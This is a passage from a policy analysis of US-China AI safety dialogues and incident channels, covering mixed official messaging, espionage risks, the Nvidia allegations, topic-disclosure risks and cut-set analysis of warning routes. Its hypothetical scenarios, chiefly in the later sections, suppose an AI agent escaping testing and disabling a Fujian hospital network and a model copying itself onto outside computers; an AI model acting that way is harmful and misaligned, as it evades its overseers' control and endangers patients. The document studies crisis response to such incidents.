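Official channels can also produce mixed messages, as the September 2026 agreement showed in a small way. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported, and named their new dialogue accordingly. The Chinese text calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson, asked about the difference, said Beijing "respects their choice of the term", which falls short of agreeing to use it. Trump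 also wrote that Xi seemed to like the name, but China has not confirmed this, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*.

The two names do little harm as long as everyone knows that they refer to the same talks. Officials also disagreed about what the talks were for, which could matter more. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". At almost the same time, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun praised the dialogue as an important pathway for making AI benefit everyone and said that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. American and Chinese delegates could arrive at a meeting with different tasks in mind,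 as they did in Geneva in 2024.

The accounts of the Shenzhen summit differ more seriously on military AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's claim that the presidents ruled out autonomous AI in major military actions, alongside a Xinhua report in which Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Both accounts may be accurate, since Bessent could have been describing a private exchange. But a Chinese officer relying on Xinhua's version would not know of any military commitment, and an American relying on Bessent's might later accuse China of breaking one. Nine days before the summit, Bessent had said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

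### Why some ambiguity is useful

Clearer labels would remove much of this confusion, but they could also make unofficial talks useless for trying out ideas. If a scholar who suggested limits on a type of autonomous weapon had to disclose a ministry's approval, the suggestion would become an offer, and a refusal would embarrass the ministry. If the scholar had to say that no official had heard of the idea, the other side might ignore it.

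Governments also need deniability for some bargains. Kennedy could promise to remove the missiles from Turkey partly because he could keep the promise secret. Participants did not fully acknowledge that the deal was official until 1989, according to a National Security Archive text republished by Portside.

But although the public did not know about that promise, Dobrynin knew that it came from the president's brother. A government can therefore deny a message in public while making sure that the recipient knows who sent it. The people who had to act on Feklisov's words, by contrast, were unsure of his standing. Uncertainty about the sender is useful mainly when a speaker is floating an idea and nobody has to act on it soon. It has no such value in a warning about an escaped AI agent, because the recipient would spend the first hours working out whether to believe the warning.

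### Remedies and what they cost

Participants could begin by stating their mandates. For example, a participant could say, "This is my own idea, but officials know I am raising it", which would inform the listener without committing anyone. Participants could also say who will receive a report of the meeting. This takes little effort, though speakers may lie or may not know how others see them. Feklisov could hardly have corrected the State Department that afternoon, since he did not know it had taken his lunch conversation for a Soviet offer.

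Before acting on an unofficial message, a government can ask an official contact whether the speaker has authority. In 1962 that would have meant asking Dobrynin about Feklisov. A senior diplomat at the Soviet embassy later recalled that the embassy was unsure whether Feklisov or John Scali had made the proposal, so an honest answer would have made Washington more cautious. But Dobrynin's denials in 1971 show that an answer may not settle the matter. Asking can also end a proposal, because a government that was only testing an idea must then adopt it or disown it. It makes sense to ask only when the message would change what a government does.

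The incident channel needs stricter authentication. The two governments could exchange lists of the people who may send a warning, along with a way to confirm each message over a separate line. This would show that a message came from the right office, though not that its contents were true.

Agreed summaries work better for commitments than for warnings, because they take time to write. Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that his Track 2 group understood how differently the two sides defined autonomous weapons only when both "put things down in print". Translation could turn even a word like "system" into "platform". A summary should therefore exist in both languages and record disagreements as well as agreements. The presidents' understanding on military AI would be a good candidate, since a page listing which actions count as "major" would be more useful than another interview. Summaries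 of unofficial talks can leave out names so that people still speak freely.

Summaries help only if both sides accept them. Kissinger's memoranda recorded what the Americans thought Moscow had promised, but the Soviet delegation took a different position within days.

Each government also needs one office that compares reports from all its channels and records who made each report, when, and where that person heard it. These records are the most direct protection against double counting, since they can reveal that two reports totalling 64% came from one source and justify only 31%. The office could also notice when two of its own officials are describing an agreement differently, and ask them to stop.

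Choosing who runs the office is difficult because that person needs enough access to the leader to know about private channels, but should not also be competing to produce the reports the office compares. Kissinger had that access, but he was also a negotiator and a rival of Secretary of State William Rogers. Nixon suspected that Kissinger's position on arms control owed a lot to his wish to get the better of Rogers.

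In late 2026 this task would probably have gone to the trade negotiators, who were already coordinating the AI talks. Fudan University analysts expected the dialogue to lean towards trade and export controls as a result. Trade negotiators might mistake a safety warning for a bargaining move. A small staff outside the trade team would be a better choice. It should have a duty to tell official negotiators about anything that affects their talks, but no power to block a warning, because then one cautious official could silence every channel.

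## Espionage, influence operations and leaked capabilities

Dialogues regularly bring people with sensitive knowledge together with people from a rival state, which attracts the attention of intelligence services. A service may try to recruit a participant, and a government may use the meetings to shape what the other side believes. Participants can also reveal useful knowledge without being asked.

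### A think tank as cover

In February 2017 a recruiter for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences contacted Kevin Mallory, an American from Virginia, on a social media site. According to CCAS, an Indian think tank, the recruiter spoke to him by phone and then introduced him to a possible client. Mallory flew to Shanghai in March and April to meet this man, who said he worked for the academy.

Mallory was an obvious target. According to the FBI affidavit published by the Justice Department, he had worked for government agencies and defence contractors and served on active duty in the Army between 1990 and 2013. He had held a Top Secret clearance for much of that time, and he spoke fluent Mandarin. On his return in April, customs officers found $16,500 in his bags after he had declared carrying no more than $10,000. The Daily Universe, a university newspaper, quotes a message he allegedly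 sent his Chinese contact: "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid for." The FBI arrested him that June, and a jury convicted him in 2018.

The academy is a real research institution, one of the largest of its kind in China, run by the Shanghai city government. But the FBI had assessed since at least 2014 that Chinese intelligence officers used the academy's name as cover, according to the Justice Department's announcement of the arrest. An American invited by the academy therefore can't tell from the letterhead whether a scholar or an intelligence officer sent the invitation.

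Recruiters also approach people who don't yet have access to secrets. Officers from the Shanghai branch of China's Ministry of State Security befriended Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American living in China, and encouraged him to apply for jobs at the State Department and the CIA. He met his handlers more than 20 times but never got a job at either agency. A US court sentenced him to four years in prison.

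Neither case began at a safety dialogue, and the recruiter could have found Mallory online even if the two countries had held no dialogues. His case does show that a think tank's invitation is a convincing reason for a former official to fly to Shanghai, and Track 2 organisers send former officials the same kind of invitation.

Some Chinese institutions have more visible links to intelligence. CCAS describes CICIR, the Chinese partner in the unofficial cyber talks that began in 2009, as a numbered bureau of the Ministry of State Security. Unlike someone who meets an officer posing as a scholar, an American who knows this can decide what to say, and may even welcome a quick way to reach the ministry.

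### The Nvidia allegations

Companies have far more contact with foreign customers than scientists have at dialogues, and the Nvidia case of late 2026 involved such contact. US officials have accused a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips, of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, according to The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of his contact with the former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him 11 days later, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

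Huang told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy, and told senators that he did not believe he had given her sensitive information. Nvidia said its board had no reason to think anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, and China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "a smear", as The Straits Times reported. Outlook India's *Jensen Huang Resigns* noted in mid-November that nobody had publicly accused Huang himself of espionage and that no court had established the allegations.

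Whether or not the claims are true, the case shows what business contact could expose. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* (2026), Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, names two kinds of information. Details of Nvidia's designs could help China make better chips, and knowledge of the company's conversations with the White House and Congress could help Beijing predict American export controls. Nvidia can restrict access to its designs, but any executive who lobbies in Washington knows something about what the government is planning. That is a reason for AI companies to have security engineers handle incident contacts, since they neither lobby nor sell anything.

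The allegations also affected chip policy. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed for possible smuggling, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang concedes that computers containing Nvidia chips have reached China illegally but says Nvidia never knowingly diverted them. Lawmakers from both parties pressed for new laws, including one bill that would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are and another that would give Congress a bigger role in reviewing export rules. Nvidia, which had long resisted tighter controls, signalled that it might support some limits, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

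The scandal did not cause all of the tightening. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule on remote access requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia had warned investors about the proposed rule in July, months before the allegations appeared. The scandal does not seem to have harmed the AI dialogue so far. Bessent promoted the incident channel in a speech two days before Huang resigned, without mentioning the controversy, and Trump and Xi met a week after the resignation.

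### Delegates with instructions

Governments can also influence a dialogue through the people they send. Guest and colleagues note that Soviet participants in the Pugwash conferences had closer ties to their government than the Americans did. The clearest record of Soviet control is the Communist Party's secret decision of December 1980, which required the Soviet Academy to clear its delegates and their instructions.

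The decision proves political control, which is different from spying. Some delegates may well have reported to the KGB, but the decision shows only that Moscow wanted to settle beforehand who would speak and what they would say. Moscow didn't always succeed. Soviet participants disagreed openly with one another at Pugwash in 1967.

A government can mislead the other side through its choice of delegates, even if every delegate is sincere. Suppose a third of China's AI specialists favour strict limits on training powerful models, and a ministry approves a delegation in which six of the nine members do. The Americans would conclude that such limits had twice as much support as they do. A government that wanted to hide its experts' worries could instead choose delegates who don't share them. American organisers can guard against this by reading what other Chinese specialists publish. They can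 also invite people by name instead of asking an institution to send a group, though their own preferences will then influence the selection.

A host can also reward friendly visitors. Visas, meetings with ministers and another invitation next year are valuable to a scholar who studies China, and a think tank needs its partner's goodwill to hold the next round. These incentives can lead a participant to drop an awkward question without any bribe. Public accounts of the AI dialogues don't describe this happening, although participants would be unlikely to mention it, or even to notice. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to find non-partisan funders, which removes one source of pressure.

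### Safety talk as a weapon

American sceptics worry that Beijing could use talk of safety to slow American companies while its own catch up, and to loosen export controls. Guest and Williams mention a complaint among US policymakers that Washington has to make concessions before China will talk at all.

A participant could also speed up a rival's AI development by exaggerating. Guest and Williams describe how someone might hint at a secret project with impressive abilities, a claim listeners could not check during a live discussion. Security agencies tend to assume the worst about a rival, so they might then race against a system that does not exist. Guest and Williams suggest debriefing participants after a meeting to find out whether it left them with a skewed impression. They also acknowledge that dialogues can correct such errors, and they don't know which effect is stronger.

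Beijing is also suspicious of Washington. Chinese officials have tended to treat American proposals to limit a technology as traps, and the Nvidia affair gave them new grounds for suspicion. In Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026), Chinese experts accuse Washington of exploiting the case to push through more chip curbs. They warn of a "chilling effect" on American technology companies that must put political demands ahead of business. The US government also had a non-political reason for new curbs, since it was investigating possible smuggling. But if new chip restrictions and an American safety proposal arrived in the same week, a Chinese official would have some reason to connect them.

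Each side may be partly right about the other, because a proposal can reduce a danger and still favour the government that makes it. It is more useful to ask whether the proposer would accept the same obligation, and how much the other side would lose if the proposer cheated, than to argue about motives, which rarely settles anything. Incident warnings do well by both measures, since a government that sends an honest warning loses little if its rival later stays silent. A pause in training does badly unless each side can check that the other has stopped.

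### Which topics are safe

Guest and Williams, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judge each possible topic by whether discussing it could spread know-how and whether it could reveal capabilities.

Participants may reveal capabilities deliberately, perhaps to build trust, or by accident, while discussing something that seems harmless. If an engineer says that her company has started testing its models for skill at designing viruses, her listeners may infer that the newest model has some of that skill. A sudden increase in safety precautions suggests that a company has made a large advance. Even advice on running a test can be revealing if it is useful only for models above a certain level of capability.

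The table sorts nine topics by these two risks. Guest and Williams do not rate test results or incident reports separately, so those two rows extrapolate from what they say about unpublished findings.

| Topic | Helps a rival build | Reveals current abilities | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines and safety rules | Low | Low | Participants can discuss them without technical details |
| Published safety research | Low | Low | The rival can already read it |
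| Anomaly detection (noticing when a model behaves unusually) | Low | Some | It adds little to performance, but a method may depend on details of one system |
| Tests for evading human oversight | Some | Some | A rival could hardly use this ability as a weapon, but the methods may help in building agents |
| Tests for offensive skills such as hacking | High | Some | Testers have to draw out the skill, which teaches others to do so |
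| Test results from unreleased models | Low | High | A score shows what a model can do without showing how to build it |
| Training on human feedback | High | Low | It makes models more useful as well as safer |
| Unpublished incident reports | Some | High | An account of an accident may show how the system works and what it can do |
| Protection of model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) | High | Low | Someone who knows the defences can look for ways around them |

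Some of these ratings depend on what the rival already knows. If an American AI agent has broken into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital's engineers can see much of what it did, so an American report would reveal little about the agent's abilities. A report of an accident that China had not detected would reveal far more. Governments will therefore be most reluctant to report accidents the other side has not detected, even though it needs those warnings most.

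Safety research can also have unintended uses. Guest and Williams cite research on the inner workings of models that seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts. An American who shared a better filter for blocking dangerous requests might also be improving Chinese censorship, because China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Research on keeping AI systems safe when they interact with one another is a better candidate for sharing, because an accident could involve systems from both countries, and neither country could fully prevent it alone.

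Participants can often discuss the low-risk topics using public information, but Guest and Williams accept that many conversations would be more productive if people could describe problems in unreleased systems. They leave open how to weigh that benefit against the risk.

It is also unclear how much more dangerous disclosure makes an AI race. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models. In the older one, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, a race becomes more dangerous when the competitors know more about one another's capabilities. In a later one, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, this happens only when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. Both models rely on strong assumptions, so Guest and Williams think national security is a sounder reason for caution about disclosure.

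### What participants risk

Guest and colleagues warn that attending a dialogue could also damage a participant's career or credibility, because outsiders may see meeting people from a rival country as improper. Officials may regard the conversations as unauthorised attempts to conduct foreign policy.

An investigation can do lasting damage without proving any spying, as the case of the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee showed. Former officials have particular reason to be careful because many hope to return to government, and a security officer reviewing their clearance may ask about every trip to a Chinese think tank. Such questions are reasonable after the Mallory case, but a harmless pattern of visits may look much like a suspicious one.

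Travellers to China also risk detention. China has stopped some Americans from leaving, and its broad anti-espionage law may make an engineer unsure which documents are safe to carry. Chinese participants probably run greater risks, because they have less protection against their own government if it decides they said too much.

No government is widely reported to have detained someone, or withdrawn a security clearance, for attending an AI safety dialogue, but fear of this can still change who attends. A retired diplomat or a professor with a secure job can take the risk more easily than an engineer who works on unreleased models, so the people who know most about a misbehaving system are the most likely to stay away.

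### Precautions and what they cost

Governments can require participants to clear their topics beforehand. This prevents some leaks and protects participants, who can later show that they had permission. But officials tend to refuse unfamiliar topics, and participants then stick to the approved ones. In Siegfried Hecker's view, close supervision weakened the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons scientists and still did not protect them from the Cox Report. Central approval would also give otherwise separate channels a shared cause of failure. Approving a list of topics once a year would do less harm than examining every agenda.

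Briefings are less burdensome. A counterintelligence officer can explain how recruiters use think tanks, and participants can leave their usual phones and laptops at home. Guest and Williams's analysis covers only what people say about agenda topics, and even a perfect agenda would not stop someone from copying a participant's laptop. Business people need this advice as much as scholars do. Huang said he had never received a government briefing about the Megaspeed executive, and he told senators that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

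Debriefings can expose exaggerated claims and recruitment attempts, but they also turn participants into sources for their own government. A Chinese scientist who expects every remark to reach the Pentagon will say less, even if the organisers want the Pentagon to get a report.

Publishing an agenda makes it harder for critics to portray a meeting as a conspiracy, but it also lets governments press for changes and encourages participants to repeat positions that will look good at home. Guest and colleagues suggest a compromise in which organisers name some participants and publish a summary afterwards, but never reveal who said what. They would also invite people from other countries so that fewer outsiders see the meeting as part of the contest between Washington and Beijing, although this increases the number of people who might leak.

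Adding channels raises the risk of a leak. Suppose that each American participant has a 1% chance of giving away something sensitive at any one meeting. A dialogue that brings ten Americans to two meetings a year has an 18% chance of at least one leak a year. With four such dialogues, the chance rises to 55%.

But those figures hold only if all participants are equally well informed. If the people in three of the dialogues know nothing secret, the chance falls back to 18%. A rival also gains less from hearing a fact a second time, although the repetition may confirm it. And a government that closed the dialogues would still face hackers, smugglers and recruiters on social media.

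The safest channels to add are those whose members know few secrets, such as meetings of professors about published research. An incident line is riskier because someone on it has to know how an unreleased system works, though that person can still keep to a short script agreed in advance.

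## Choosing and connecting a set of channels

Another dialogue among professors would leak little information, but it would not help a government that has to report an escaped AI agent in the middle of the night. Planners can find out what a set of channels lacks by using a method that engineers apply to power stations and aircraft.

### Finding the most dangerous combination

The method has five steps:

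1. List the jobs that must survive a break in relations.
2. For each job, write down every channel that could do it.
3. Mark what each channel depends on, such as the leaders' consent, a law, a funder, one well-connected person or a meeting place.
4. Find the smallest combinations of losses that would stop the job.
5. Add the channel that breaks the most dangerous combination, even if another would be easier to fund.

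Comparing test methods can wait for months, so it needs little protection from interruption. Warnings and explanations of intent are urgent, and suggesting ideas informally becomes more useful when official talks stop.

One job for these channels would be to warn Beijing that an American AI agent has got into a Chinese hospital's computers. In this simplified inventory, a channel fails if it loses any item in its row.

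| Channel | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Incident channel | Company tells Washington; leaders' consent; working networks |
| Military telephone link | Company tells Washington; leaders' consent; working networks |
| Embassy | Company tells Washington; open embassy |
| Company to hospital | Legal clearance; working networks |

Engineers call a group of losses that stops the job a cut set. A cut set is minimal if restoring any one of its items would reopen a route. Planners can find the minimal cut sets by removing one item from every row, in every possible way, and then discarding any group that contains a smaller one. That leaves four:

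- the company does not tell Washington, and it lacks legal clearance to call the hospital
- the company does not tell Washington, and the networks fail
- the embassy closes, and the networks fail
- the leaders withdraw consent, the embassy closes, and the company lacks legal clearance.

Losing any one channel would not stop the warning, but a single event could close several. For example, a cautious legal department might advise the company not to contact either Washington or the hospital. The company's silence is therefore probably the biggest danger. No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*.

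A second official hotline would need the same three things as the incident channel, so it would not remove any of these cut sets. Another yearly conference would not remove any either. A route that starts with the victim would help more. If the hospital's network provider could send traces of the intrusion to the American cybersecurity agency, the agency could question the company directly. The company could still refuse to answer, but that would be harder than staying silent when nobody had asked.

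Reporting rules and an approved list of facts that companies may send abroad would also reduce the danger without requiring a new channel. Singer recommends that the government work closely with AI developers so that talks with Beijing don't reveal trade secrets or national security information. These developers could also help draft the list.

The method treats each dependency as either working or broken, so it would miss a Chinese scientist who keeps attending meetings but stops saying anything useful. Planners may also overlook a dependency. Governments would probably keep their finished lists secret, because a list would show opponents of contact what to cut, but they could still ask outsiders for help with the first step. Kimmel suggests that Washington invite public comments on which AI safety efforts would suffer without Beijing's involvement. Washington also invited public comments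 when it was planning a trade board with China.

### Keeping a channel ready

Washington and Moscow agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange short notices in a fixed format, day and night. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers them as a model for AI. Staffing such a centre around the clock takes a lot of effort for a line that might carry two warnings a year. A dormant channel, such as a list of emergency numbers, takes almost no effort, but the numbers go out of date.

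*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (2026), by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a narrow, voluntary line that officials would keep "operationally warm" through routine exchanges. These exchanges need not reveal anything new. Kyle Chan's idea of "selective sharing", which China Daily reported, would let officials begin with incidents that are already public.

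If the two sides exchange test messages at a fixed time, such as every Tuesday, a missed message shows that something has changed. They can also agree beforehand to try the embassy if nobody answers within two hours, because they may not be able to arrange a replacement once the line is down. A state also has little reason to cancel a small weekly test as a political protest, since hardly anyone would notice.

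Every post needs a named deputy, preferably from another office, so that one purge or scandal doesn't remove both people. A State Department official directs the American nuclear centre, and a senior military officer is traditionally the deputy. For an AI centre, Elmgren and Koh suggest a State Department director and a deputy from the American testing institute. They would pair China's foreign ministry, which lacks technical expertise, with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. They prefer civilian hosts because political disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts.

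Unofficial dialogues, like the official line, need money committed several years ahead, since a funder may lose interest just when relations are worst. But guaranteed money can keep a useless dialogue going. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. A funder could guarantee five years of support and decide after the third year whether to extend it.

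### Passing messages to officials

Suppose a Chinese scientist at a workshop tells an American colleague that a model has copied itself onto outside computers. The American may have no idea whom to call. US government agencies have had a system for urgent threats, known as CRITIC, since 1959. It carries their warnings to top officials, including the president. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a single project to build very advanced AI, would adapt this system to dangerous AI capabilities and allow government contractors to send messages. Washington could extend the same right to a few people in unofficial dialogues, under rules like these:

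- The sender separates what they saw from what they heard, and says who else knows.
- A duty officer acknowledges the message within an hour and must pass it on, with comments if necessary.
- Officials, not the scientist, then question the other government.

Organisers should tell both delegations about these rules in advance, or the first warning will look like spying. Limiting the rules to immediate danger would help participants keep speaking freely.

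Israeli and Jordanian emergency responders have already developed a joint procedure of this kind across a tense border. According to *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of that year's AI agent incidents, the growing number of channels in emergencies had made coordination impossible without an agreed procedure. The responders also practised working together in a simulated earthquake.

Someone in each capital also has to keep track of all the channels. In China, responsibility for AI is split among the Cyberspace Administration, several ministries and the economic planning agency, so an office with authority over all of them would have to do it. In Washington, a presidential group called the Super Intelligence Force is a plausible choice because it is already developing ways to report AI incidents, although it is not a regulator.

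Godek and Elmgren propose a joint coordinating group that would review incidents and have subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Their plan comes closest to a connected set of channels, because it would adapt existing military lines for accidents with military AI. But a joint group may stop meeting when talks stop, so each government would still need its own overview of the channels.

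Other proposals focus on particular lines. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggests either a dedicated line or an agreement to report AI incidents on existing hotlines, modelled on a 1971 US-Soviet agreement about nuclear accidents. Using existing hotlines would be quicker, but AI warnings would depend on lines that Beijing has sometimes ignored. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, and for advance notice of large training runs. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the article by Kelly and colleagues, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient global communications system. Such a system could reduce the danger from network failure, which appears in two of the four cut sets.

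### A hospital during a Taiwan crisis

In a hypothetical scenario, China is holding large military exercises around Taiwan and has suspended official talks with Washington. The suspension covers the incident channel, which was still under construction in November 2026, according to Report, but has opened by the time of the scenario. An AI agent escapes from testing at an American company and disables a hospital network in Fujian, the Chinese province facing Taiwan, so doctors can't open patients' records. Beijing suspects that Washington is trying to stop the hospitals from treating wounded soldiers.

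The company's engineers notice the escape three hours later. The table shows how their warning then travels. All the times in it are guesses, except the one for the military link.

| Channel | Sender | Time | Where it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to the hospital's network provider | Security engineers | 1–3 hours with legal clearance, days without | The company's lawyers |
| Suspended incident channel | Duty officer in Washington | Minutes to send | A desk where nobody may reply |
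| Embassy | US ambassador | 4–12 hours | The foreign ministry, while it looks for technical advice |
| Leaders' hotline | White House | Hours, if Beijing answers | Xi's staff |
| Military telephone link | Pentagon | At least 2 days | China's defence ministry |
| Track 2 contact | Former American official | Minutes to send, perhaps days to reach a decision-maker | A scholar afraid to pass it on |
| Scientific contact | AI researchers | Days or weeks | The limits of what the logs can show |

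Every route except the company's own works better if Washington learns of the escape quickly. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes named contacts at AI companies and a government agency, with 24-hour phone lines. It points out that American nuclear plants must report incidents within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity.

A reporting law can still require a report too late. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. In Fujian, waiting for confirmed harm could mean waiting until a patient died. Gomez, Harré and colleagues developed their own criteria, which they tried on ten incidents, and these treat a developer's loss of control as enough to alert other countries.

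The network provider's engineers would probably believe the company, because they could check the times and network addresses it gave them against their own records. Some might already know their American counterparts. Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu have worked with Microsoft, Google and Meta on security standards for language models, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*. But the engineers could not tell from their records whether Washington had ordered the attack.

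The ambassador could officially deny that the incident was a deliberate attack, though Beijing might suspect a cover story. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote in November 2026 that it was unclear how either capital would reassure the other in such a case. Beijing's best evidence would be a denial through the embassy and technical records sent separately by the company, with a shared reference number to help Chinese officials match them. Both could arrive within a day, but if the company had no legal clearance to send its records, Beijing would have only the ambassador's word while it decided whether to retaliate.

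The duty officer could still send a notice over the suspended incident channel, but whether anyone read it would depend on what the suspension meant. The two governments could agree beforehand that a suspension stops meetings and replies but that each side keeps reading incoming notices. A government could then suspend the channel to show its anger without missing a warning.

A call on the military link requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh, so the link is too slow for a sudden crisis but suits fears that build up over days. In 2020, the Pentagon reportedly used it to reassure Beijing that no American attack was coming. The leaders' hotline is also unreliable because Beijing may not answer. Elmgren and Koh report that it left calls unanswered after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese and an American aircraft collided near Hainan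 in 2001.

A scholar in Beijing might believe that a former American official was sincere but doubt that he knew the facts. The official's message would still be useful if it persuaded someone to see the ambassador sooner. Scientists could help later by agreeing on what the records show.

If a Chinese AI agent damaged an American hospital, the warning might take longer. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends dedicated incident lines between developers and the authorities. But according to Delo, many of China's best technical experts work at institutes that cannot demand companies' internal logs. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, the developer might not know about it, because someone else could have been running it.

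### One strong line or several weak ones

Suppose an official line stays open in 85% of crises, and the recipient believes its messages 90% of the time. The line then works about 77% of the time. Suppose each unofficial channel has a 40% chance of reaching an official, who acts on the message 30% of the time. Each channel then works 12% of the time. Even if the unofficial channels fail independently, at least one of four works about 40% of the time, and it would take 12 to match the official line.

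With these invented figures, the four weak channels are better only if the official line stays open in fewer than about 45% of crises. Official lines have a mixed record. According to War on the Rocks, Washington used its hotline to Moscow during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and again in October 2016, when President Obama warned Vladimir Putin about election interference. Beijing's failure to answer calls suggests that its line to Washington is much less dependable.

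To protect a line from suspension, both presidents would have to exempt it by name and officials would have to use it routinely, because better equipment would not solve that problem. These steps take little money but a lot of political effort, and either government could still go back on its promise. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

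In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan calls Track 2 talks valuable but says there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". He is probably right about urgent warnings, though he might be expected to favor official talks because he ran them. One protected line is a better use of money when a message needs authority and both governments are willing to agree to protect the line before a crisis. If they refuse, or if the purpose is to float proposals, the money would do more good spread across several unofficial channels that don't all need the same ministry's permission.

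Even a strong line between two states needs a second route, such as an embassy, for confirming messages. Participants in the workshop reported in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) noted that in a world with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communications between the other two.
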